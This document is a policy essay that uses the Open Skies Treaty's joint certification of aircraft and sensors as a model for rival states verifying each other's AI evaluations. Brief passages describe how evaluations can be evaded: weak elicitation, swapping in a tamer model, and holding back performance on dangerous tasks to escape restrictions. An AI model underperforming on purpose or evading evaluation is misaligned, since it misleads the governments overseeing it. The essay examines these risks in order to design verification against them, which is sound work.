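# The Open Skies Treaty as a model for AI testing between rival states: jointly certified instruments and shared results

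## The Open Skies Treaty and the problem of believing a rival's AI tests

The Treaty on Open Skies is an arms-control agreement that lets its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photograph it. Former enemies negotiated it at the end of the Cold War. They did not trust each other's inspectors, so they agreed to check the cameras together, ride on the same aircraft and share the pictures. Governments that test artificial intelligence now face a similar problem. When a government body reports that an AI model is safe or dangerous, a rival state has little reason to believe the report, because the body serves its own state and chose its own test.

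### What an AI evaluation measures

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The evaluator runs the model in a test harness, which consists of the tasks, prompts, tools the model may use, settings, computing budget, scoring rules and logging. A national evaluator is a government body that runs these tests, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

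In an invented example, an evaluator wants to know whether a model can break into a computer. It sets up a small server with one known flaw and hides a random string of characters behind it. It tells the model to find the string and gives it a command line, a limit of 100 commands and ten fresh attempts. A program compares each answer with the hidden string. The log shows four successes, and the evaluator publishes a score of 40 per cent.

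A different evaluator could get a very different score from the same model. If it counts the task as solved when any of the ten attempts succeeds, a model with a 40 per cent chance on each independent attempt will pass more than 99 times in 100. The chance of ten straight failures is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 per cent. Without the command line, the model's score might drop to zero. Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to draw out a model's best performance, and weak elicitation, deliberate or not, can make a dangerous model look harmless.

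The American evaluator's tests of Chinese models show how this works between rivals. CAISI's job is to assess "U.S. and adversary AI systems", and it is also part of its parent agency's effort to advance American leadership in AI. For its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, CAISI chose 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in five domains. It then placed 35 models on a single scale, using a method adapted from educational testing that estimates the models' ability and the tasks' difficulty together. On that scale, 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a given task, so a model with an even chance would rise to 75 per cent, and with 400 extra points to 90 per cent.

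The result put DeepSeek V4 roughly eight months behind the leading American models. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, the model also did worse in CAISI's private testing than DeepSeek's technical report suggests. An official in Beijing cannot rerun a private test, and an official in Washington has no better reason to rely on the developer's figures.

Safety findings meet the same resistance. In 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models responded to 94 per cent of malicious prompts in a jailbreaking test, where the prompts try to talk a model out of its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models (CADE, *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*). CAISI may have measured this correctly, but a rival government can't tell an honest result from a slanted one.

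Access is also unequal. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 with open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run the model, and CAISI (2026) completed an assessment 22 days later without needing China's permission. Chinese evaluators cannot examine the strongest American models in that way because their developers keep the weights private. The full CAISI report on GLM-5.2 has an appendix on how the evaluators set up their tests. This is useful to readers who already trust the evaluators, but a rival would have to take their word that even a very full description is accurate.

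### From a refused proposal to a treaty

The idea behind Open Skies is decades older than the treaty. In *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, US President Eisenhower (1955) proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other's aircraft photograph their countries. His stated aim was to lessen the danger of a great surprise attack.

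The Soviet leadership refused, arguing that the flights would simply legalise espionage, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* recounts. The objection had some force, because Soviet officials could already learn a good deal about the United States, an open society, while American planners knew little about Soviet forces or where they were. Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, added two arguments, which Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues quote in *Open Skies* (2004). He said that both countries were so large that either could hide whatever it liked, and that the plan left out forces stationed in other countries, where the Americans were building a network of bases.

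Aerial inspection returned to the agenda at a security conference in Stockholm between 1984 and 1986, where delegates argued over whose aircraft to use. NATO governments wanted the inspecting state to bring its own. Soviet negotiators objected that such an aircraft could carry intelligence equipment to observe installations outside the inspection. Neutral states offered their planes as a compromise, but the Soviet side rejected this too. The final text left the choice of aircraft to mutual agreement, with no rule for what should happen if the two states failed to agree.

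George H. W. Bush revived Open Skies on 12 May 1989. His version included the members of both NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, and he presented it partly as a test of Mikhail Gorbachev's new policy of openness. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Revives Ike's 'Open Skies' Proposal* reported his argument that day that Soviet willingness to accept the flights would itself be informative.

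Negotiators met in Ottawa in February 1990 and in Budapest that spring, but did not agree on the main points. The Soviet Union wanted to keep large areas closed. Its East European allies did not want to depend on Soviet technology, and mainly wanted to fly over the Soviet Union itself. After the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, the Soviet side accepted flights over its whole territory, provided that they used Soviet aircraft and sensors. The other governments would have preferred to bring their own planes but accepted the condition. This compromise became the taxi option, the right of the observed state to insist on its own aircraft and sensors.

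Ministers signed the treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved by then, so negotiations that began between two blocs ended in an agreement among individual states. Russia, Belarus and Ukraine did not ratify it until 2000 and 2001, which delayed its entry into force to 1 January 2002. Membership later reached 34. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) lists the remaining 32 members on its page *Open Skies Consultative Commission*. The commission, which meets in Vienna, is the treaty's governing body. Every member has a seat, and the commission settles technical rules and disputes by consensus, so a single objection blocks a decision.

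The preamble, in the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), gives the treaty's purpose as greater openness and transparency in military activities, and adds that it should help with arms-control monitoring and crisis prevention. The two largest members stood to learn the least because both had reconnaissance satellites, and the Congressional Research Service judged that the flights would add little to what either knew about the other. Most of the other governments had never before gathered hard information of this kind themselves.

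### Partisan inspectors and shared equipment

Under the Open Skies Treaty, each member lets the others make short-notice flights over its territory with agreed aircraft and sensors, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Making a Better Open Skies Treaty* (2021) describes. The treaty calls the state that conducts a flight the observing Party and the state beneath it the observed Party. The observing Party's personnel work for their own government and are not presented as neutral. Trust was meant to come from joint checks on the equipment, the presence of both sides during the flight and equal access to the data. If these safeguards worked, the crew's loyalties mattered much less.

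Arms-control treaties with many members often use inspectors from an international institution. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, examined a database of 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They found that treaties among many states used such inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time, while treaties between two states relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. They argue that an international institution spares governments the work of coordinating hundreds of mutual inspections, and that its findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. They recommend a purpose-built inspectorate for any future AI treaty.

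Open Skies is a reason to think that a treaty among many states can also work with partisan inspectors, at least for a time. This matters for AI because national evaluators already exist, and a new international inspectorate would have to recruit in a difficult market. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the frontier of AI earn perhaps $500,000 to $3 million. National evaluators have to compete with the same salaries, but they do not have to start from nothing.

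### Instrument, conduct and results

The comparison with AI testing has three parts, one of which concerns the instrument. Every Open Skies member had the right to take part in certification, the joint examination that an aircraft type and its sensors had to pass before use. The treaty also limited the cameras' ground resolution, the smallest distance at which two neighbouring objects appear separate, to no finer than 30 centimetres. At that level, Dunay and colleagues explain, an analyst could reliably identify major weapon systems but not study them in detail. The AI counterpart of the aircraft and its cameras would be a test harness that rival evaluators had examined together. It is much less clear whether anyone could limit a harness in the same way. A camera's resolution is a length that both sides can measure over a calibration target, a pattern of known dimensions on the ground. For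 a harness, the nearest equivalent to that target would be a reference model, a fixed AI model whose test behaviour both sides already know.

When the observing Party brought its own aircraft, flight monitors from the observed Party rode along to check that the crew kept to the rules. At least 20 people take part in any observation flight, according to the OSCE's *20 years of Open Skies*. In an AI version, staff from both evaluators would watch the agreed harness run on the model. They would also need to know that it was the right model, because a developer could substitute a tamer version by copying some files, whereas a state with 72 hours' notice of a flight cannot swap one airfield for another.

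The last part is sharing the results. Any Open Skies member could request copies of the data from any flight, including flights it took no part in. The copies had to be first-generation duplicates of the original recordings, so that every government could do its own analysis. For AI, this would mean that every participating state could obtain the evaluation records themselves, instead of the published summary it usually gets from another state today. The analogy is weaker here because photographing an airfield doesn't change it, but test questions that circulate among governments can end up in the next model's training data, and the model then scores well because it was trained on the answers.

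As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a detailed version of this comparison. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, mentions Open Skies in one sentence as an example of verification outside the United Nations. It then discusses hardware restrictions, on the grounds that software spreads easily and evades monitoring. No states run an AI regime modeled on Open Skies either, so any detailed AI version of the treaty is hypothetical for now.

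The nearest earlier analogy concerns computer security. Code and Dagger's *Russians Over Wichita* asked Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the US National Security Agency, whether Open Skies could work in cyberspace. Inglis pointed out that far more actors can operate in cyberspace than can produce an aircraft. He thought something similar might still be possible, but only after exchanges between experts and better cooperation among allies, with Russia and China joining last. Frontier AI may be more like aircraft in this respect, since only a few developers can build the strongest models.

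Other writers have drawn lessons for AI from arms control, mostly to answer different questions. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) studied three types of nuclear agreement and focused on AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips. Baker concluded that certain preparations would reduce the foreseeable problems of verification to a level that nuclear arms control had managed before. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws on 18 expert interviews to examine how states could check compliance with rules on large-scale AI development and deployment. Both works focus on compliance with agreements, but a credible evaluation can be useful even without one, for example when a government wants to know whether a foreign model could help someone build a weapon.

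*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) addresses the difficulties of joint testing more directly. It warns that evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities involve sensitive national-security information that could leak to the other side, and that a partner might plant a backdoor, a hidden means of access, in jointly developed infrastructure. At Stockholm, Soviet negotiators had much the same fear about NATO's aircraft, which the Open Skies Treaty addressed by letting their side inspect the equipment before it flew.

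## How Open Skies states certified aircraft and sensors together

The negotiators had to agree on what an aircraft could carry before anyone could inspect it. Article IV of the treaty allows four kinds of sensor and limits the resolution of each.

| Sensor | Finest resolution | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Panoramic and framing cameras | 30 centimetres | Daylight photographs |
| Video cameras | 30 centimetres | Pictures that the crew can watch during the flight |
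| Infrared line scanners | 50 centimetres | Heat images by day or night |
| Sideways-looking radar | 3 metres | Images through cloud and in darkness |

An aircraft may carry at most one panoramic camera, which sweeps from side to side, and three framing cameras, which take one rectangular picture at a time. Every sensor must be commercially available to all members, so no state can bring a camera that the others cannot buy and study. The treaty bans other equipment for collecting electronic signals, except what the aircraft needs to fly. The sensor covers open only from outside, so the crew cannot take pictures on the way to the agreed starting point.

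### Why a limit on sharpness helped

Dunay and colleagues recount that Western governments at first wanted a large and varied set of sensors, but the Soviet Union would accept only optical cameras and a radar with a resolution of 10 metres. In August 1990 the American and Soviet foreign ministers, James Baker and Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed that the equipment should work in all weathers, which in practice meant better radar. The final radar resolution limit of 3 metres was still too coarse to pick out individual vehicles reliably, so observers had to rely mainly on the cameras. Western negotiators also obtained infrared scanners, which are useful in dark northern winters.

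The Russian side objected to a general category of electro-optical sensors, which would have covered many kinds of electronic cameras. Western governments accepted the narrower category of video cameras because it left a way to introduce electro-optical sensors later. That option became important when the market moved away from film.

The limit on resolution made the flights easier to accept. A rival could count a government's tanks but not see details such as their antennas, as Spitzer explains in *Cooperative transparency* (2019). The members also banned crews from transmitting images during the flight, so that nobody could use the images to aim an immediate attack.

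However, Dunay and colleagues trace a vast amount of the treaty's technical rules to the resolution limit and call it a notable obstacle to putting the treaty into practice. Hungary and Romania managed without any resolution limit or minimum flying height under their own bilateral Open Skies agreement, so aerial inspection can evidently work without a ceiling on performance, at least between two medium-sized neighbours. It is hard to imagine the US or Russian military agreeing to that.

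### A week with another state's aircraft

Annex D of the treaty sets out the certification procedure. The state presenting the aircraft, called the host, must give all other members at least 60 days' notice of a seven-day examination period. The others have ten days to say whether they will take part. Unless the members agree otherwise, no more than 40 visitors may come, with at most four from any one state. At least 14 days before the start, the host sends them a description of every part of each sensor, photographs of the sensor outside the aircraft and instructions for operating it in flight.

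The visitors begin with an inspection on the ground, which can last up to three periods of eight hours. They compare the sensors with the documents, trace how the parts connect and watch a demonstration of the controls. The host must give them access to the whole aircraft and open compartments or remove panels when necessary to examine a sensor. Visitors can bring video cameras, sound recorders and hand-held computers, but need the host's approval for anything else. They can take measurements and keep their notes, which the host has no right to read.

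The host also gets some protection. The visitors may not damage the aircraft or alter its electrical or mechanical structure. Both sides list every item the visitors carry on board, and the host can check afterwards that they have removed everything, since an inspector could otherwise leave a device behind.

The aircraft then flies over calibration targets in clear daylight. The visitors can check the targets' dimensions beforehand, using equipment that the host must supply. Their representatives ride on the aircraft to watch the sensors operate, and they can follow the film from the opening of the cassette to development. Host and visitors analyse the images together and write a report giving the lowest height at which each camera may operate.

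The aircraft counts as certified unless the participants fail to agree on the report, in which case it may not make observation flights until they resolve the issue. A state that did not take part cannot reject the result. If no other state sends anyone, the host carries out the flight examination and writes the report alone.

This rule gives a suspicious government a good reason to send experts, because it loses its say if it does not. It also makes each signature more informative, since every participant could have refused to sign. But it lets any participant ground an aircraft, and Annex D does not require a technical reason.

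### From painted bars to a minimum height

The calibration target for a camera is a series of black bars on a white background. The bars come in groups, and within each group the white gaps are as wide as the bars. Germany's target, painted on folding aluminium sheets, has 19 pairs of bars. They range from 50 centimetres wide to 6.25, and each pair is about 11 per cent narrower than the one before. Under the treaty's rules, a camera's resolution is the width of the narrowest bars that people can still tell apart in the picture.

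Article II of the Open Skies Treaty describes ground resolution as the smallest distance between two objects that look separate. Specialists in aerial photography usually measure it as the width of one black bar plus one white gap. The negotiators could not agree on a method before the signing, partly because some feared that a camera might prove sharper than its nominal limit, so they left the decision to the Open Skies Consultative Commission. In Decision 3, of 29 June 1992, the Commission chose to count only the bar. A resolution of 30 centimetres under the treaty is therefore 60 centimetres by the specialists' usual measure.

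According to Dunay and colleagues, the decision disappointed many participants because the pictures would be much less sharp than they had expected. An analyst could still tell a car from a truck or a tank. The decision also surprised many observers, although an appendix to Annex D had already equated resolution with the width of the smallest distinguishable bar. The treaty thus described resolution, its most important number, in two ways that could differ by a factor of two.

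The Commission converted the 30-centimetre limit into a minimum height for each combination of camera, lens, film and filter. It could do this because the finest detail in a photograph becomes coarser roughly in proportion to the aircraft's height. People on board can check the height, whereas nobody can measure a photograph's sharpness until the film is developed.

To find that height, ten inspectors from different countries examine the negative through a magnifier. Each names the narrowest pair of bars they can tell apart. The team discards the highest and lowest answers and averages the other eight.

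Suppose a camera photographs the German target from 2,000 metres. Of the eight inspectors whose answers count, five choose the 25-centimetre bars and three choose the next pair, at 22.3 centimetres. The average is 24 centimetres, which is finer than the 30 centimetres the treaty allows. The aircraft must therefore fly at a minimum height of 2,500 metres (2,000 × 30 ÷ 24).

The full calculation also corrects for contrast, because bars are easier to separate when the black and white differ strongly:

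minimum height = average of H × (30 ÷ L) × (0.4 ÷ K)^0.45

H is the aircraft's height in metres when it took one picture, and L is the width in centimetres of the narrowest bars the inspectors could tell apart in that picture. K is the modulation, a measure of contrast. If the target's white panel is C times as bright as its black panel, K equals (C − 1) ÷ (C + 1). The agreed standard of 0.4 corresponds to a brightness ratio of about 2.3 to 1. The exponent of 0.45 came from laboratory work on several lenses. The average covers at least five pictures.

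If the white panel in the example is three times as bright as the black one, K is 0.5. The correction is then 0.8 to the power of 0.45, or about 0.90, and the minimum height falls from 2,500 metres to about 2,260. The strong contrast had helped the inspectors see finer detail; at the agreed standard contrast, the same camera would have resolved only about 26.5 centimetres from 2,000 metres. The aircraft therefore doesn't need to climb as far for the resolution to reach 30 centimetres.

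An aircraft's pressure altimeter does not show the aircraft's height above the ground, so the members needed a further rule to apply the result in flight. The Open Skies Consultative Commission's *Decision Number Thirteen to the Treaty on Open Skies* (1994) covers this calculation and distinguishes altitude above sea level from flight levels, which follow surfaces of constant air pressure. Pressure readings also have errors, and Dunay and colleagues report that members in practice tolerated resolutions from 25 to 35 centimetres. For the camera in the example, before the contrast correction, that range corresponds to flying heights of about 2,080 to 2,920 metres.

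One early objection to the method was that its formula leaves out haze, which also affects resolution. American test data later suggested that the formula works well in clear weather, which Annex D requires for the flights.

Dunay and colleagues describe a program that could have replaced the inspectors' eyes by comparing a digital image of the target with a model of it. For a video image taken from 900 metres, people put the resolution at 17.7 centimetres and the program at 17.3. They recommended using the program only as a supplement, because the simplicity of judging by eye might be what made the result credible. An inspector with a magnifier does not have to trust anybody's code. In AI testing, the target's counterpart is a reference model, which nobody can check by looking at it.

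### Rehearsals and the first certifications

The members had almost ten years to practise while they waited for ratification. In October and November 1992, aircraft from Denmark, Russia and Canada tested three very different radars in Hungary, flying over targets made of metal reflectors instead of painted bars. The Commission used this experience to write more detailed rules.

In June 1997 Germany held a trial certification of its own aircraft at Köln-Wahn, under the treaty's full conditions. Twenty countries wanted to take part, and the organisers had to select 40 observers, who worked in three groups at the aircraft, the film laboratory and the calibration target some 80 kilometres away. On each of two days the aircraft circled over the target for about five hours. All 24 combinations of sensor, film, filter and height passed, but the aircraft crashed three months later. Dunay and colleagues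 attribute the trial's smooth running partly to the documents, which participants received in English and Russian four weeks beforehand.

A larger exercise in August 2001 exposed a weakness in the method. Aircraft from Canada, Hungary, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom flew over two targets at Fürstenfeldbruck, near Munich. All the equipment performed as expected, but the minimum heights obtained with a German and a French target differed by 20 per cent because the targets' bars had different spacing. A camera with a minimum height of 2,500 metres over one target could have had a minimum of 3,000 metres over the other. Dunay and colleagues recommended that the members agree on a single type of target. For the real certifications, the Commission gave states the right to specify which target they would use.

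Once the treaty was in force, the members set aside the first seven months of 2002 for certification. Hungary, Ukraine and Russia scheduled a joint examination in Germany in April. The United States presented its aircraft in Ohio in May, and the United Kingdom and Bulgaria shared an examination in July. Ten other countries, including Canada, France and Italy, used a common set of cameras in a pod that fits under the wing of a C-130 transport aircraft. They needed only one examination, in France in June, because the members agreed that the result for one aircraft and its pod would be valid for all ten.

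By the end of July, the equipment of 16 states had passed certification. Russia had become more accommodating after 1996, which helped the Commission simplify the procedure. Hosts could now submit minimum heights from their own earlier tests, and the visitors only had to confirm them.

These successes mostly concerned cameras. The members found it much easier to put a sensor on the list than to build one and agree on how to test it. In 2004 the American and Russian infrared and radar sensors were still under development. By 2019, according to Spitzer, the Commission still had not agreed on a revised procedure for certifying modern heat-sensing cameras.

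### From film to digital cameras

The rule on commercial availability made the treaty depend on the market for aerial cameras, which began to move from film to digital in 2000. A member that wants to change its sensors must give 90 days' notice and have the new ones certified. The Commission can approve improvements to existing sensor categories without sending an amendment to national parliaments. Its sensor group began intensive work on digital cameras in 2006, and after many tests the Commission admitted them as video cameras, the category Russia had insisted on years earlier.

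This made certification longer. The owner now makes its own test flights to establish the right heights, then submits documents on the sensors, the processing software and the test results. It demonstrates the procedure to other members at a preliminary event. Members then meet again to deal with any remaining questions before certification.

Digital processing also made new kinds of cheating possible, because software can alter an image or keep a hidden copy. Under the safeguards Spitzer describes, the teams seal the storage devices after a flight for transport to the processing station. Inspectors and experts from both sides are present while the operators convert the raw data into an agreed format, copy the images and erase the raw data. They check the copies and the erasure, and every member receives documentation of the software. Providers of commercial satellite images have confirmed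 that their pictures do not meet the same standard of authenticity, because one company processes them without outside checks.

In 2013, Russia became the first member to present a digital system. A small Moscow company had built it from 40 small cameras with consumer sensor chips and lenses. The American government took eight months to sign the certification document, so the system did not fly on a mission until July 2014. Spitzer attributes the delay to American agencies that were suspicious of how much information the camera could gather. Other officials eventually prevailed by arguing that a resolution of 30 centimetres is equivalent whether it comes from a digital camera or film.

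That argument was right about resolution but did not fully answer the objection. Spitzer acknowledges that digital images add colour and are easier to process. The treaty's resolution limit only covers how close together two bars can be and still appear separate, and an analyst may learn more from a colour image than from an equally sharp black-and-white one. The best reply was that every member could obtain the same images and buy similar cameras.

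Every government had the right to buy a camera, but they did not all have one at the same time. American officials had campaigned for digital sensors since 2005, but the United States did not award the contract for its own system until February 2016. In 2019, Spitzer expected that system to be certified in late 2020 or spring 2021. American agencies were therefore examining a type of equipment that their government had long recommended but did not yet have, which probably did not make them less suspicious.

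The dispute resumed in 2016, when Russia asked to put digital sensors on its Tu-154 aircraft. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Treaty on Open Skies* summarises the debate. Critics argued that Russia would gain more precise intelligence than other members. Defenders replied that the move to digital sensors was inevitable and that Russia would benefit little, because all members could buy the data. The United States authorised a flight by a Russian jet with the new equipment on 28 June 2016.

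### The dispute over the Tu-214ON

Russia presented a new long-range aircraft, the Tu-214ON, for certification in September 2018. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported that 72 experts from 23 states examined it at Kubinka, near Moscow, from 2 to 11 September. The treaty usually limits visitors to 40, but the members can raise the limit by agreement.

At the end, the head of the American delegation refused to sign the report. The other 22 states had approved the aircraft, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Denies Russian Plane Permission for Reconnaissance Flights, Official Says* (2018). The Russian official Sergei Ryzhkov complained that the American delegate had given no reasons and had cited direct instructions from Washington. This is the Russian side of the dispute, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* also describes the refusal as unexplained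 and adds that the camera had already been approved in 2016 for two other Russian aircraft.

The War Zone's *U.S. Refuses To Allow New Russian Planes To Fly Open Skies Flights* mentions wider American complaints about Russian restrictions on American missions and about Russia's new sensors. But on 18 September the United States told all members that it would approve the aircraft, according to a State Department spokesperson in Russian Aviation's *US to approve certification of Russian Tu-214ON plane on September 24* (2018). An American representative signed the report in Vienna on 24 September, again without explaining the delay.

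The refusal lasted 13 days and probably did not cause Russia to miss any flights. Air Force Times' *US, Russia remain at impasse over nuclear treaty flights* (2018) noted that none had taken place that year, and Spitzer blames a separate dispute between Georgia and Russia for stopping them. The episode still matters for any plan to have rivals certify each other's equipment, because a single government could withhold the certificate even though nobody publicly identified a technical fault in the aircraft. Majority voting would remove this veto, but a state could then be outvoted on a camera that would photograph its own military bases, and few governments would join a treaty on those terms.

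### What the inspectors could miss

A state that wanted sharper pictures than the treaty allowed had a motive to make its camera perform badly during certification. The camera in the earlier example resolved 24 centimetres from 2,000 metres, so its minimum height before the contrast correction was 2,500 metres. If its owner had secretly blurred the image until the inspectors could separate only the 30-centimetre bars, they would have set the minimum height at 2,000 metres. The owner could then have removed the blur and collected 24-centimetre images on later flights. An AI developer has a similar motive to hold back a model's performance if a high score on a dangerous task would lead to restrictions.

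Germany used filters that reduced the sharpness of its camera, so that the aircraft could fly below cloud without breaking the treaty's resolution limit. Software can sometimes reverse a blur if the analyst knows its exact form and the image contains little noise. In a simulation by Dunay and colleagues, processing made the four engines of a blurred airliner visible again. Russian officials took this possibility seriously and requested the German filters for extensive laboratory tests, which confirmed that the loss of detail was irreversible.

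Sensors can also be checked after certification. The observed Party must provide a calibration target near the airfield where the pre-flight inspection takes place. Either side can request a pass over the target during a demonstration flight or the observation flight itself, which would probably reveal whether a camera had become sharper since certification.

Inspectors had more difficulty ruling out hidden equipment. They could look behind panels but could not take the aircraft apart, and they needed the host's permission to use most tools. If a state has several aircraft of the same type with identical sensors, the treaty requires it to present only one, so inspectors might never examine the others as closely. The Soviet military evidently thought certification was insufficient, because its fear of concealed sensors was the reason for the taxi option.

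A camera that complied with the resolution limit could still show details smaller than that limit. Dunay and colleagues reproduce an aerial image in which each pixel covers about 70 centimetres of ground. The white lines on a sports field are partly visible in it, although they are only about 10 centimetres wide, because they stand out against the grass. The bars on a calibration target measure whether people can separate neighbouring objects, which is harder than detecting a single bright object on a plain background.

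Article IV lets members challenge a sensor after certification. If experience with an aircraft leads a member to think that a sensor no longer matches the certified version, the member notifies all the others. The aircraft's owner must then repair, adjust or replace the sensor as necessary. On request, the owner must also prove in a demonstration flight, the next time the aircraft is used, that the sensor matches. Other members who share the concern can send people to take part. Members who remain unconvinced can take the matter to the Consultative Commission, where the owner can block any decision against it.

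## Who flew, whose aircraft was used and who received the images

Certification determined what an aircraft could carry, but before each flight two governments still had to settle whose aircraft to use, where it would go and who would keep the pictures. The treaty left them little discretion because it set a deadline for almost every step and usually specified what would happen if they disagreed.

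### From notice to take-off

Each member has a quota that limits how many flights it may make and how many it must accept. By 1 November, members can tell one another how many flights they intend to make over each country in each quarter of the coming year. If several members want to fly over the same country at the same time and cannot agree on an order, they draw lots.

Article VI of the Open Skies Treaty, in the Government of Canada's text, requires the observing Party to give at least 72 hours' notice before its team arrives for a flight. Suppose a French team wants to land its own aircraft at Kubinka, near Moscow, at noon on a Thursday. France must notify Russia and, at the same time, all the other treaty members by noon on Monday. The notice identifies the aircraft, gives the approximate length of the flight and lists every team member with their passport number, but it does not give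 the route. Russia has 24 hours to acknowledge the notice, and can refuse the flight if the team arrives more than 24 hours late.

The notice period gives the host time to suspend exercises it does not want observed, the Congressional Research Service explains. Governments also promised to try to keep minimum notice periods from running over a weekend. According to an American government analysis hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, this was meant to spare hosts from keeping staff on constant alert.

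When the aircraft lands, both sides check that its sensor covers are still in place. The Russian Foreign Ministry says the same check takes place at every airfield where it stops in transit, which also protects the countries along the route.

Up to ten Russian inspectors then have eight hours to examine the aircraft. Under Annex F, in the Government of Canada's text, they may use X-ray and ultrasound equipment and a video probe for narrow spaces. Visitors to a certification can bring much less without the host's approval. The inspectors check whether the sensors match the certified ones and whether the aircraft carries anything the treaty does not permit. If the French team cannot satisfy them, Russia may forbid the flight. If they are satisfied, the two sides write a report, and by signing it Russia consents to the use of that aircraft. Either side can also ask for a demonstration flight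 over a calibration target.

The French team reveals its route only after it arrives. Its mission plan can cover any point in Russia, but the aircraft may not circle over one place and must stay at least ten kilometres from the border of any state outside the treaty. If the team hands over the plan at 9 a.m. on Friday, Russia has until 1 p.m. to accept it or propose changes. Russia can propose changes only because of the weather, the state of the airfields or a conflict with the treaty's rules. If the two sides have not agreed by 5 p.m., the French can decline to fly without using any of their quota.

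The aircraft cannot take off before 9 a.m. on Saturday, 24 hours after the team submitted its plan, unless both sides agree to an earlier start. It must finish the flight by noon on Monday, 96 hours after the team arrived.

The host therefore knows the route for at least a day before the flight. The Congressional Research Service judged that this notice was too short to conceal large formations of troops. Dunay and colleagues thought it was long enough to hide movable equipment, although some surprise remained. Both can be true, because a missile launcher can be driven into a shed much faster than a division can leave its training ground. The flights were probably better at revealing large deployments than individual weapons.

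A host cannot close an area to observation by declaring its airspace dangerous. It must identify the hazard, then either stop the dangerous activity or suggest another altitude, route or time that still lets the visitors observe the area. During the trial flights, aircraft passed over the White House, the launch sites at Cape Canaveral and Russian missile silos. Observation flights also take priority over regular air traffic. One trial flight over Frankfurt airport stopped all other flights there for about an hour and a half, and Dunay and colleagues doubted that anyone would repeat it.

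A host can forbid a flight, but it must record its reasons immediately and send a written explanation to all members, including more than 30 other states, within seven days.

After a completed flight, the observing Party writes a mission report covering the route, the weather, when each sensor was on and the approximate amount of data collected. Both sides sign it before the visitors leave, and the observing Party sends it to every other member within seven days of departure. The report describes how the flight went, and each government's own analysts interpret the images.

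### The taxi option as a bargain

Russia could have used the taxi option to insist that the French team fly in a Russian aircraft. During the negotiations, the Soviet Union had also suggested that all members share a single fleet. Its East European allies liked the idea, but NATO argued that it would be expensive and the fleet hard to maintain.

The final bargain protected Moscow against hidden sensors on foreign aircraft. In return, Moscow opened its whole territory, including airspace previously closed to foreigners. Western governments valued this access highly. Dunay and colleagues note that the State Department, in its analysis for the US Senate, repeated four times that the treaty did not let states close areas for national security reasons.

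Accounts differ on when the two sides struck this bargain. Dunay and colleagues say James Baker and Eduard Shevardnadze worked it out at Irkutsk in 1990. The Congressional Research Service dates the Soviet offer to November 1991, when negotiations resumed after the failed coup. The foreign ministers may have reached the compromise well before the Soviet government was ready to adopt it.

Under the taxi option, the inspected state supplies the camera and so has a reason to supply a bad one. The United States and other governments therefore insisted that a taxi aircraft carry the full set of permitted sensors. Under Article IV, an observing Party that brings its own aircraft may use any sensors up to the treaty's limits. A host that provides the aircraft must install every type of sensor, at the maximum permitted capability, unless the two sides agree otherwise. For cameras, 30 centimetres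 is both the sharpest resolution a visitor may bring and the resolution a host must provide. The host has slightly more freedom with radar, whose resolution can be as coarse as six metres, twice the treaty's limit. The host's aircraft must also be able to cover at least half the planned distance without refuelling.

These duties did not apply in full until 2006. For the first few years, a taxi aircraft needed only one panoramic camera or a pair of framing cameras.

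A host must announce in advance that it will use the taxi option, so it cannot use the option to cause confusion at the last minute. Once members have settled the schedule for a quarter, each host has seven days to say which flights it will provide the aircraft for. According to the American analysis, the host may not change this decision later. For a flight outside the schedule, the host announces its choice when it acknowledges the 72-hour notice.

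A state that insisted on using its own aircraft also had to pay to operate it. In July 2002, shortly before flights under the treaty began, Russia announced that it would normally not provide aircraft for missions starting from Ulan-Ude, near Lake Baikal. Dunay and colleagues attribute this to financial, logistical and technical reasons. At the time, Russia's only certified aircraft was the medium-range An-30, which was poorly suited to Siberian distances. In 2002 and 2003, Russia also let France, the United Kingdom and the United States each make a flight from the Moscow area without a Russian taxi aircraft.

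Moscow was thus willing to give up a safeguard that its military had once treated as essential. It may have learned to trust the inspections, but a few early flights are weak evidence of that, and the savings would explain the decision equally well. Even so, the military might not have accepted the treaty in 1992 without the taxi option.

In a similar bargain over AI, a state might let foreign evaluators test any of its models, provided the tests ran on the state's own computers. The evaluators would then have the same reason as the Western negotiators to demand a minimum standard for the equipment.

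### Two governments on one aircraft

Both sides are guaranteed seats on the aircraft, whichever side provides it. If the observing Party brings the aircraft, the observed Party may send two flight monitors and an interpreter, plus one more monitor for each sensor control station. A small aircraft on a short flight only has to carry two monitors and an interpreter.

The monitors may go anywhere on board, including the flight deck, as long as they do not endanger the flight or get in the crew's way. They may listen to the radio and take notes on how the sensors are working, and their chief may speak directly to air traffic control. But they cannot take over the aircraft, because the pilot has sole authority over safety and is responsible for following the flight plan.

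The observed Party has more control over the sensors if the aircraft leaves its planned route, for instance because of bad weather. It can prohibit the use of any sensor while the aircraft is below that sensor's minimum height, and of all sensors while the aircraft is more than 50 kilometres off course.

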